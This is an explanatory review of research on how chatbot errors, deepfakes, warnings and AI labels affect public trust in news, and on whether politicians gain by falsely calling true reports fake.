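The main evidence on whom people hold responsible for AI errors comes from an Ipsos survey of 2,000 people across the UK. It was commissioned by the BBC, which published the results in October 2025, on the same day as the broadcasters' audit. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 36% of UK adults said AI providers should ensure that AI answers are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. Another 23% said news providers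 should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary introduced the error. Separately, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

The gap between 23% and 35% may come from the wording, since people often agree with a statement when they hear it on its own. Holding an outlet responsible is also different from distrusting it, since someone could think the BBC should press AI companies for corrections without thinking less of its journalism. The EBU and BBC report more direct evidence that 42% expected errors in an AI summary to lower their trust in the original source. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* concludes that an error can "dent confidence in the outlet named alongside it".

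Ponsford presents the survey as showing that distorted answers undermine trust in publishers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* (2025) says more cautiously that errors "could" reduce trust in news, which is more accurate because people were predicting their own reactions. Asking people about a summary with errors also tells them that the errors are there. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, hardly anyone could tell a wrong answer from a right one until the researchers told them. People may also overstate what they would do. One interviewee expected to be furious and probably give up AI if a high-confidence answer proved wrong, but few of the ChatGPT users whom Ryser and colleagues questioned had even cut back. The BBC also has the same stake in this finding as in the audit. The 42% is best read as the share of people who find it natural to hold an outlet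 answerable. That is a reason to expect AI errors to reduce trust in outlets somewhat, but it doesn't measure by how much.

Blaming the outlet can be quite rational. A reader who spots an error in an AI summary of a BBC report usually can't tell whether the BBC or the chatbot made it. Imagine a reader who thinks that 2% of BBC reports contain an error of this kind, and that the chatbot introduces one into 10% of its summaries. An error appears if either of them slips, so the probability that the BBC was at fault is

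0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.17.

A second reader might think the chatbot introduces errors into only 2% of its summaries. For this reader, the probability is 0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.98), or about one half. The more people trust chatbots, the more they blame the outlet for a chatbot's error. AIB reports that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trust AI to summarise accurately, so many readers may resemble the second one. They could find out whether the chatbot or the outlet made the error by opening the linked report, though this would take a little time.

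Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots rarely credited the original source of a story. This gives news outlets some protection, because readers can't blame an unnamed outlet for a garbled summary. But the outlet also gets no credit for an accurate summary, and the chatbot may name another outlet instead.

Blanchard and colleagues found very few direct studies of how people respond to errors by chatbots that organisations run under their own names. In a well-known legal case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Readers would probably be no more forgiving of a newspaper whose own chatbot misled them.

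### How far the distrust spreads

Distrust spreads from one AI system to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) summarises work by Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. This spill-over could make a Gemini user distrust ChatGPT after a Gemini error, but it gives no direct reason to expect the same user to distrust a newspaper. If people see AI systems as a separate category, they may treat one system's error as evidence about AI in general.

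Experiments that pair a person with an AI come a little closer to the case of a news outlet and a chatbot. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged a technician who succeeded or failed at a job. Among the 219 who judged a technician with AI support, failure lowered trust in the technician on all three measures but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team. People seem to have held the human responsible, so journalists who use AI in their own work may also be blamed for mistakes in it. But the study tested an expert's failure, not a chatbot misreporting what an expert had said, and a sample of 219 could easily miss a modest effect on trust in the AI.

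Very few experiments have measured trust in a news outlet after a chatbot has misreported its coverage, and the studies described here did not measure trust in information generally. The EBU's claim that people "end up trusting nothing at all" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Some users in the study by Ryser and colleagues instead relied more on ordinary search after losing trust in ChatGPT. One participant remarked that Google isn't always right either, which is true and consistent with calibrated trust.

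How far distrust spreads may also depend on why people think an answer was wrong. An accident gives them little reason to doubt other sources, but if they suspect deliberate deception, they may wonder who else is involved. People seem to be bad at telling the two apart. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that their assistant's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Students whose assistant was always wrong rated these explanations 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The second was correct, because the researchers had given the assistant those instructions. Users of an ordinary chatbot could make the opposite mistake and see a political motive when it had only failed to find the right page.

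## Whether fakes, warnings and labels make people doubt true information

Few experiments have tested whether a chatbot's errors make people doubt other sources, but researchers have studied the same question about deepfakes for years. In an early study, *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), 2,005 people in Britain watched some or all of a video in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". The comedian Jordan Peele made the video with BuzzFeed to warn people about deepfakes. Some participants saw only the four-second insult, some saw a 26-second clip that ended with it, and the rest saw the whole video, in which Peele appears beside the fake Obama and reveals that he is supplying the voice. All of them then said whether Obama had ever called Trump a dipshit.

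| Version watched | Answered yes | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Whole video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The clips deceived no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after allowing for how much they had trusted it beforehand.

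The effect on trust was tiny, although this finding is often taken as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust. The clips raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, and being unsure was associated with trust 0.175 points lower, so the fall in trust attributed to uncertainty was only about 0.015 points. Other effects of the clips slightly offset this, leaving an overall difference of about 0.01 points. The researchers assigned people to videos at random but could not assign them to be unsure, so something else about the unsure people may explain their lower trust. Every participant saw some version of the fake, so there was no comparison with people who saw none.

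Vaccari and Chadwick summarised the finding in the Washington Post under a headline that overstated it, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. The experiment had asked only about news on social media. Chadwick later wrote that the newspaper's editors had changed the headline just before publication and that it "somewhat misrepresents our findings". The article predicts a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to carelessness about what people share. The experiment provides some evidence that uncertainty leads to distrust, but none for the later steps.

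Later experiments used more believable lies and deceived more people. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study in which deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that invented scandals had happened. Written headlines and audio recordings of the same scandals were just as convincing. This suggests that video fakes add less to the problem than the word "deepfake" implies, because a forger could deceive as many people with a headline.

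Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whether seeing more fakes makes people worse at telling real political speeches from fabricated ones. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, they varied the share of fabricated speeches shown to 2,215 participants and found no significant effect on accuracy.

Real videos can lose credibility because they look odd. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), Americans watched a lecture about viruses, and some saw it with a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture laid over it. Those who saw the distorted version rated it less credible, though the speaker said the same things. In a separate experiment, the visible flaws of a deepfake also lowered credibility. Viewers seem to treat visual glitches as a reason to doubt what they hear. This helps them resist crude fakes,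 but it could also make them doubt genuine footage filmed on a shaking phone.

### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Most people hear about deepfakes more often than they knowingly watch one, so warnings could matter more than the fakes themselves. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in two online experiments with Americans in 2020 (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a message above the video warning that computers could now make people "appear to say things they've never said".

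Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised their suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real recording by 0.73. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, but the warning showed no sign of helping people tell the two videos apart.

The other experiment used a real politician. In a 2002 debate the Republican Mitt Romney had promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", an unusual position for his party. Ternovski and colleagues showed the genuine clip to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. Of those who saw no warning, 24% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who saw one. The share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion was also 14 percentage points lower among those who saw the warning, which was two sentences long and did not mention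 him. Such a warning could help a politician disown an old recording.

These effects are large, but the experiment's design made large effects more likely. The warning appeared directly above the video, and its placement might have led a sensible viewer to suspect the video. Outside an experiment, people may read an article about deepfakes days before they see a politician's video. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may fade in that time, but they point out that people may also hear such warnings many times.

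The study by Hoes and colleagues suggests that the effects are likely to fade, since those found in the United States had gone within a week. Some ways of fighting misinformation also cast less doubt on true claims than others. Among the Americans, two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false claims by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale. The materials that made people doubt true claims lowered belief in those claims by only 0.10 to 0.13 points. Fact-checks therefore improved discernment in the United States, and none of the other materials clearly did. In Poland, news coverage that described misinformation without saying how common it is made discernment worse.

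Even coverage that described misinformation as rare lowered Americans' belief in true claims by 0.13 points. The subject itself may make people wary, whatever the article says about it. Yet most of the materials in that study had no measurable effect on trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions.

### What readers of a German newspaper did

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires that people filled in minutes after seeing the test material. A field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, also tracked its readers' behaviour for months afterwards. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short quiz about AI images lowered readers' trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, but also made them visit its site more and cancel their subscriptions less often.

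The newspaper invited readers to take a quiz between 25 February and 9 March 2025, by e-mail or through a pop-up on its site, and 17,199 did. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were made with AI. The others saw real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken. Readers got 88% of the geography questions right but only 28% of the AI questions. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have got 25% right.

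The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person.) Concern was already high, so this meant a rise from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale that ends at 6. Trust in news fell by about 0.1 standard deviations on an index that combined six outlets and platforms. The figures in the July 2026 update by Campante and colleagues show how small the changes were for each:

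| Outlet or platform | Average trust after the geography quiz (0 to 3) | Difference after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public television) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

Trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell by the equivalent of about one reader in 50 moving down a single step. Trust in *Bild* and Instagram fell more than twice as much, but it fell for every source, good or bad, much as it does when people become more sceptical in general.

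In the three days after the AI quiz, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% relative to the other group, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. The effect shrank steadily and was no longer statistically significant after the first five days. It came from heavy readers, who already visited more than 11 times a day, while light readers did not change their habits.

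After five months, retention was also 1.1 percentage points higher among subscribers who had taken the AI quiz than among those who had taken the geography quiz, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues put the extra revenue at €456,000 a year. However, the result rests on few cancellations. The published rates imply that, of roughly 3,000 subscribers in each group, about 90 left after the AI quiz and about 125 after the geography quiz. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true effect could be as small as 0.3 points or as large as 2.1.

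A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no remaining effect on concern or trust. It was a weak test of trust in the newspaper because these readers gave the *Süddeutsche* an average of 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no room for a difference to show.

### How a source can become more valuable as trust in it falls

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and choose between sources. Suppose a newspaper gets 95 of every 100 stories right and free online sources get 85 right. AI fakes then spread, and the newspaper's checks miss a few, so it gets 92 right, while the free sources get only 70 right. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but its advantage over the free sources has grown from 10 correct stories per hundred to 22. Someone who reads 100 stories a month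 and would pay €1 for each extra correct one would not have bought a €15 monthly subscription before the fakes spread, but would buy it now.

In the model itself, an outlet's accuracy depends on the variance of its errors, σ, and a higher variance means less reliable reports. AI fakes add an amount Δ to the variance of ordinary outlets. An outlet that can filter out fakes adds only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its advantage over the others therefore grows by

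Δ − αΔ = (1 − α)Δ.

If α is 0.25, the newspaper suffers a quarter of the damage that its rivals do, and its advantage grows by three-quarters of Δ. If α is 1, fakes fool the newspaper as easily as they fool its rivals. Its advantage stays the same while its reports get worse, so the model predicts that demand for it will fall.

Lower trust scores in surveys don't necessarily mean that AI errors and fakes leave people trusting nothing. Someone who thinks information in general has become worse can sensibly give every source a lower score and still rely more on the best one. A survey would show the *Süddeutsche*'s readers as less trusting, even though they relied on the newspaper more.

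The experiment does not prove that readers reasoned as the model describes. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change, though the model implies it should rise. The AI quiz also came from the *Süddeutsche* itself, so it may have persuaded readers that the newspaper knew about fakes and took them seriously. Campante and colleagues did rule out some other explanations. Readers did not click on more articles about AI after the quiz, and those who found the geography quiz hard behaved no differently from others who took it. The effects on visits and retention were larger for readers who found the AI quiz hard, as the model predicts, but those readers may have differed in other ways. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which has an interest in showing that publishers can profit from readers' worries about AI.

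A larger trial should help settle this. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the registration for a second experiment at the same newspaper, describes a plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups, up from 100,000 in the original plan. One group received an e-mail with an article on how to recognise deepfake videos, including a quiz. Another received an e-mail with an ordinary article, and the third received nothing. Comparing the last two groups will show how much any e-mail from the newspaper increases visits. The experiment ended on 1 October 2025, but its registry entry lists no results.

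### How far subscribers stand for the public

Of the people who took the quiz, 94% already subscribed to the *Süddeutsche*, and about half were 60 or older. They gave the newspaper nearly the highest possible score for trust before anyone mentioned AI. They had also chosen to accept its invitation to take the quiz. They were probably more likely than most people to respond to worries about fakes by turning to a source they trust.

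The model's prediction is different for a reader who thinks newspapers are no better than social media at catching fakes, and so assumes that α is 1. Hearing that there are more fakes gives this reader some reason to pay less attention to news altogether. It gives them no reason to buy a newspaper, even one that is in fact better at catching fakes, because their choice depends on how skilled they believe the newspaper to be.

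*It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) cites research showing that people turn to alternative news channels as they grow more sceptical of news outlets. It suggests that a growing belief that mainstream news is full of false information may be driving the shift. The same warning about deepfakes could therefore lead a loyal newspaper subscriber to turn to the *Süddeutsche* and a critic of the press to turn to an anonymous Telegram channel, because each would choose the source that seemed most reliable.

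The experiment is good evidence that losing trust need not lead people to give up on news, because in this group it did not. However, it provides little evidence of how common that response is. The quiz had no effect on light readers' visits, which suggests that the response may be limited to people already strongly attached to an outlet. A further test could give the same quiz to a random sample of the public and record which sources they used in the following weeks.

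### Whether training can avoid the damage

Warnings encourage people to be suspicious but don't specify what to be suspicious of. Training could work better if it taught people to recognise fakes, but two recent experiments had opposite results.

For *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video from the University of Amsterdam about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about using the same tools to make art, a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had really happened.

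The video about disinformation made people more likely to call an item fake, whether it was or not. The odds of a "fake" answer rose by 16%, enough to raise the share of such answers from 50% to about 54%. People did not get better at telling true from false. On a measure where zero means guessing, the group that saw the disinformation video scored 0.14 and the group that saw no video scored 0.12. The art video had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, but the two video groups did not differ significantly. It is therefore unclear whether people reacted to the warning about disinformation or to learning what AI can do.

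Most participants who saw the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore", but they then changed only about one answer in 25. People who tell a pollster that they no longer know what to believe may also keep nearly all their beliefs.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, had more success with 1,200 Americans. They compared a group without training with groups that received one of five short lessons:

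- a written list of common errors in AI-made images, such as inconsistent lighting;
- the same list with example images;
- a game about spotting the errors;
- practice at telling real images from fakes, with immediate feedback;
- an explanation of how AI generates images.

Participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved their ability to spot deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. Earlier lessons of this kind had often made people doubt real images as well. Geissler and colleagues kept theirs short and focused on a few errors anyone could see. People rarely look for such errors unprompted. In one study the researchers cite, only 2% of participants examined images systematically, for instance by zooming in.

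The simplest explanation for the difference is that the Amsterdam video gave people a reason to be suspicious but no way to act on it, whereas four of the five American lessons gave people something to look for or a chance to practise. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun offered some support for this, reporting that written information and interactive games both helped people recognise AI-made video and audio of politicians.

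But the two experiments also set different tasks. The Canadians had to decide whether an event took place, which is also what voters usually want to know. Looking for a misshapen hand can show that an image is fake, but not whether the event happened. A real photograph with a false caption would pass every visual check on the list. Visual errors also disappear as image generators improve, so a lesson that works this year may give people false confidence the next. The *Süddeutsche*'s readers were already doing little better than guessing in early 2025.

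Even a good lesson may do some harm that an experiment of this size cannot detect. If one in 20 of the images people see is fake, a lesson that improves the detection of fakes by 13 points produces 5 × 0.13 = 0.65 extra correct judgements per 100 images. If it also made people reject another 0.7% of the 95 real images, they would make 95 × 0.007 ≈ 0.67 extra mistakes, cancelling the gain. With about 200 people in each group, Geissler and colleagues could have ruled out a large fall in trust in real images but not one that small. The lesson could still be worthwhile if believing a fake does more harm than doubting a real image, as it might in the last days of an election campaign.

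### Labels on AI-made content

A label avoids the need for training by telling people directly that something was made with AI, but readers take it as information about accuracy. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, describe earlier experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate even when the headlines were true. In one experiment, the effect was the same whether a person or a machine had written the headline. The researchers who ran it thought readers took the label to mean that AI had done all the work without human supervision.

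*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed that AI labels lower perceived accuracy in a nationally representative sample of UK adults, but found few wider consequences. The effect was about as large for one-sided texts as for balanced ones. People also react this way outside the news. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which admitting to using AI reduced trust, even among people who had already suspected AI use.

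Labeling content as AI-generated can make readers worse at telling true information from false. The label makes them less likely to believe an AI-written summary even when it is correct, and it does not warn them about false stories that people invent without AI. Labels that mark a claim as false do not have this problem, but someone has to check the claim first.

Warnings on some items also make items without warnings more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on this implied truth effect, which occurs even when researchers explain to participants how the labels work. Some of this added trust is reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are AI-made and a platform labels 12 of them. Of the 88 unlabeled posts, 8 are AI-made, or about 9%, compared with 20% of all posts. Readers therefore have reason to trust the unlabeled posts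 somewhat more, but not to conclude that none are AI-made.

The same review describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI-written profiles. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. News sites that use AI for only some articles create the same kind of mixture, so an outlet that labels only a few articles may lose more trust with each label than one that uses AI throughout.

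Prajod and colleagues tested whether an outlet can limit the damage by explaining exactly what it used AI for. They had 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles from a fictional news outlet. ChatGPT had either lightly edited each article or written most of it. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a single line saying that AI had been involved, and others had a longer statement that described the role of AI, said that a human editor had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

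The one-line disclosure made no noticeable difference to trust, but the longer one lowered readers' trust scores and their willingness to subscribe. Its assurances about human editors evidently did not make up for the extra attention it drew to AI. Readers were also more likely to ask for an article's source when it carried a disclosure, especially a long one. In interviews, they said they asked mainly because the topic interested them and secondarily because they doubted the article.

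These results are tentative because the study had only 40 participants. Everyone also read the articles without disclosures before the ones with them, so boredom or growing familiarity with the task may explain part of the difference. The results do fit a larger pattern in which details that help readers check a story work better than details about how it was produced. In another experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe, readers trusted articles labelled as AI-generated less, even though they considered them accurate and fair, and listing each article's sources reduced this loss of trust.

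About two-thirds of the 40 participants nevertheless preferred the long statement, the version that lowered their trust. Most of those who preferred the single line wanted the option to open the details.

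## Whether politicians gain by calling true reports fake

Schiff and colleagues compared how much support politicians keep when they respond to a scandal by staying silent, apologising, denying the story or claiming that it is fake. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults and published the results in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024. Politicians who called a true story fake kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The lie usually worked when people had read about the scandal, but usually not when they had seen it on video.

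Each participant first learned about one of four real scandals, in which a politician had made offensive remarks, mostly about race or gender. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none were still active in politics. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript. Except when the politician stayed silent, participants then read his or her response, which the researchers had written.

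| Date | Participants | Evidence | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |
| May 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty claim (with or without a fact-check), rallying claim |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty claim |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |
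| November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |

Both claims call the story false. In the uncertainty claim, which Williamson quotes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the politician adds that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the rallying claim, the politician says opponents "would say anything to hurt me" and appeals to supporters' loyalty.

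Participants then used five-point scales to say whether they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. They also said whether they believed the story and trusted the media.

After written reports, the uncertainty claim and the rallying claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively, compared with staying silent. Political psychologists usually consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support the politician when he stayed silent, and 32–34% said so when he called the story fake. In the larger repeat in November 2022, the shares were 58% when he stayed silent and about 49% when he called the story fake.

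### Who came back

Average support rose among members of the politician's own party, independents and members of the other party, so Schiff and colleagues conclude that the tactic works across the political spectrum. But a higher average can mean that people became supporters or just that they became less hostile. The breakdown in *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* separates the two. These are the shares who agreed that they would support the politician after reading about the scandal in the larger November 2022 experiment:

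| Participants | Silence | Uncertainty claim | Rallying claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| Independents | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Other party | 3% | 6% | 4% |

Most of the new supporters came from the politician's own party. In the other party, the main change was that fewer people strongly rejected him. The share who did was 72% after silence, 55% after the uncertainty claim and 59% after the rallying claim. In the two other experiments with a published breakdown, the share of supporters rose by 8 to 18 points in the politician's own party and by 1 to 6 points among independents. In the other party, the share of supporters fell by 2 to 5 points in three of the four comparisons with silence and rose by less than a point in the fourth, though fewer people strongly rejected him.

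A false denial therefore seems most useful to a politician whose own voters are wavering, for example before a party primary. It might also help in a general election if opponents who dislike him less are less likely to turn out against him, but the experiments did not measure turnout.

### Doubt or loyalty

The uncertainty claim had no more effect on independents than on the politician's own party, although Schiff and colleagues had expected it to work mainly on people in the political middle. They had expected the rallying claim to work mainly on loyal supporters. It did work best in the politician's own party, where it raised average support by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised average support in the other party by 0.17.

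The evidence about belief is also mixed. In three experiments, support rose after written reports but belief in the scandal did not clearly fall. Participants were asked whether they believed "the story about the politician", and some may have been unsure whether that meant the scandal or the denial. In the last experiment, they were asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who read no response, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. With this clearer question, both claims created some doubt, and about the same amount.

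Doubt about the scandal is probably not the only reason the tactic works. In the May 2021 experiment, people who believed the politician's denial were no less likely than others to believe the scandal, which makes little sense if they were reasoning about the facts. Some may have liked a politician who fought back, or accepted the excuse without thinking about what it implied. The evidence that the tactic raises support is much stronger than the evidence about why it does.

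Neither claim reduced trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim than after an apology, but Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporting was right. A politician can apparently benefit from one false denial without reducing trust in the media. The result also doesn't support the fear that each denial makes the next one easier, although the experiments tested only a single exposure and no more than a third of participants trusted the media to begin with.

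### What AI adds to an ordinary denial

The October 2021 experiment is the most relevant to the argument about AI because it compared the uncertainty claim with a plain denial, which politicians could make long before deepfakes existed. The uncertainty claim did better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It did better than a plain denial by 0.06, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the plain denial's slight advantage over an apology. The true benefit of mentioning misinformation could be zero or as much as about 0.14 standard deviations.

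Even that small benefit, if it exists, came from politicians calling written reports "false and misleading", without mentioning AI. They used the word "deepfake" only in response to videos, where the tactic mostly failed. The best-known experiments on the liar's dividend therefore show that politicians can gain by calling true reports fake, but not that AI has increased the gain.

AI could still matter indirectly. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may have become more believable now that people expect so much false information. Their experiments can't test this, because all the participants lived in the same period. Researchers could test it by telling some participants that convincing fakes are common and others that they are rare, then showing everyone the same scandal and plain denial.

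In an experiment in the Netherlands, Hameleers and Marquart (2023, *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*) showed 788 people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a European commissioner, talking about the European Union's climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check stating that the video contained inaccurate claims. Others read one stating that the video was a deepfake made by the "climate lobby" to hide the truth. A comparison group read neither.

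Both false fact-checks made the genuine video less credible, and the one that called it a deepfake did no more damage than the milder one. People also found the deepfake fact-check itself less believable, though this may be because it blamed a climate lobby and sounded like a conspiracy theory, not because it mentioned AI. Neither fact-check changed support for the climate policy. A real denial by the politician on the tape might damage the video's credibility less, since an accusation from a supposedly neutral fact-checker should be more persuasive.

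### Whether video still protects the truth

Schiff and colleagues' finding that false denials don't help politicians caught on video is widely quoted, but the evidence for it was mixed even at the time. In February 2021, neither claim helped a politician whom participants had seen on video, though the difference between text and video was only just statistically significant. In November 2022, the uncertainty claim again didn't help, but the rallying claim raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, and its effect was no longer clearly smaller for video than for text.

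One possible reason is that more people knew about deepfakes by the second experiment, when the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. The second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and recruited participants through a different company. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno suggest in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that such claims may become more effective as awareness grows.

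The comparison between text and video is also flawed, as the researchers acknowledge, because the politician called the text "false and misleading" but the video a "deepfake". The deepfake accusation is harder to believe because it means that someone faked the video deliberately, while a written story can be wrong by mistake. Some of the protection that people attribute to video may instead have come from the less plausible excuse.

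*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a later experiment in Germany, which found that politicians benefited greatly from falsely calling a video a deepfake. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

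Participants rated the politician's leadership about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. The difference is about one standard deviation, ten times the gap between the uncertainty claim and an apology in the American experiment with written reports. Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the deepfake claim and the apology. The American research likewise found no significant effect on trust in the media when it compared the claim with silence.

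However, the German experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent or simply denied being drunk. The apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk at work, which would lower anyone's ratings. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference arose because the deepfake claim made people more suspicious of the video. Even after the claim, participants on average leaned only slightly towards thinking the video was manipulated. The experiment is good evidence that a politician can do better by lying than by confessing, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from blaming AI.

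The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students who could not vote for either politician. Slurred speech may be unusually easy to dismiss as fake, since slowing down a recording can produce it, while faking a specific racist remark takes more work.

More recent evidence suggests that people have become poor judges of whether a video is real. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants who knew that some clips might be AI-made correctly identified only 64% of the real clips as real. Most participants in Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) believed that synthetic videos were real, and those who said they were very familiar with deepfakes were no better at recognising them. Neither study tested the effect of a politician's denial. But if false denials of video failed in 2021 because people thought video was hard to fake, people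 have much less reason to think so now.

### How much better fakes could change the odds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance that a recording is fake as judged by a voter who knows it has passed a detector. Let *p* be the share of such recordings that the voter thinks are fake. The detector catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine recordings. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recording which passes is fake is

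*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and it does not flag a recording that a politician calls fake. A voter who thinks 5% of recordings are fake should then give the denial about a 1% chance of being true. That chance rises to about 12% if the voter thinks 40% are fake, and to about 36% if AI video also improves so much that the detector catches only 20% of fakes. AI can therefore make false denials more believable both by making fakes seem common and by making them harder to detect.

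These invented figures show what a careful voter should conclude, but real voters may use the detector's result differently or ignore it. In WashU's account of its research on fake scandals, people were more likely to doubt a scandal that made their own party look bad, whatever the evidence, so a better detector would do little to persuade them.

Digital signatures that a forger cannot copy could solve part of the problem. A voter who understands and trusts a video's signature has no reason to believe the video is fake. But once most genuine recordings have signatures, unsigned ones look more suspicious. If 90% of genuine recordings were signed and no fakes were, the voter who started with a 1% chance should conclude that an unsigned recording that passes the detector has a 10% chance of being fake. A politician recorded by a bystander with an old phone could then more plausibly call the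 recording fake.

### What a fact-check can undo

In the May 2021 experiment, some participants read the uncertainty claim followed by a short fact-check, which described the politician's denial and then stated that there was evidence he "did make the comments as originally reported". The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than with silence.

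Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend. The result is encouraging but tentative, because there was little dividend to eliminate. In the fact-checking experiment, the gain from calling a true report fake was less than half the average across the experiments and could have been due to chance.

The fact-check also did not clearly punish the politician for lying. He ended up about where he would have been if he had said nothing. If that holds in general, and only a quarter of voters see the fact-check, he keeps about three-quarters of the gain and loses nothing among the rest. Publishing a correction would reduce the reward for lying without giving politicians a reason to stop. (The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty.)

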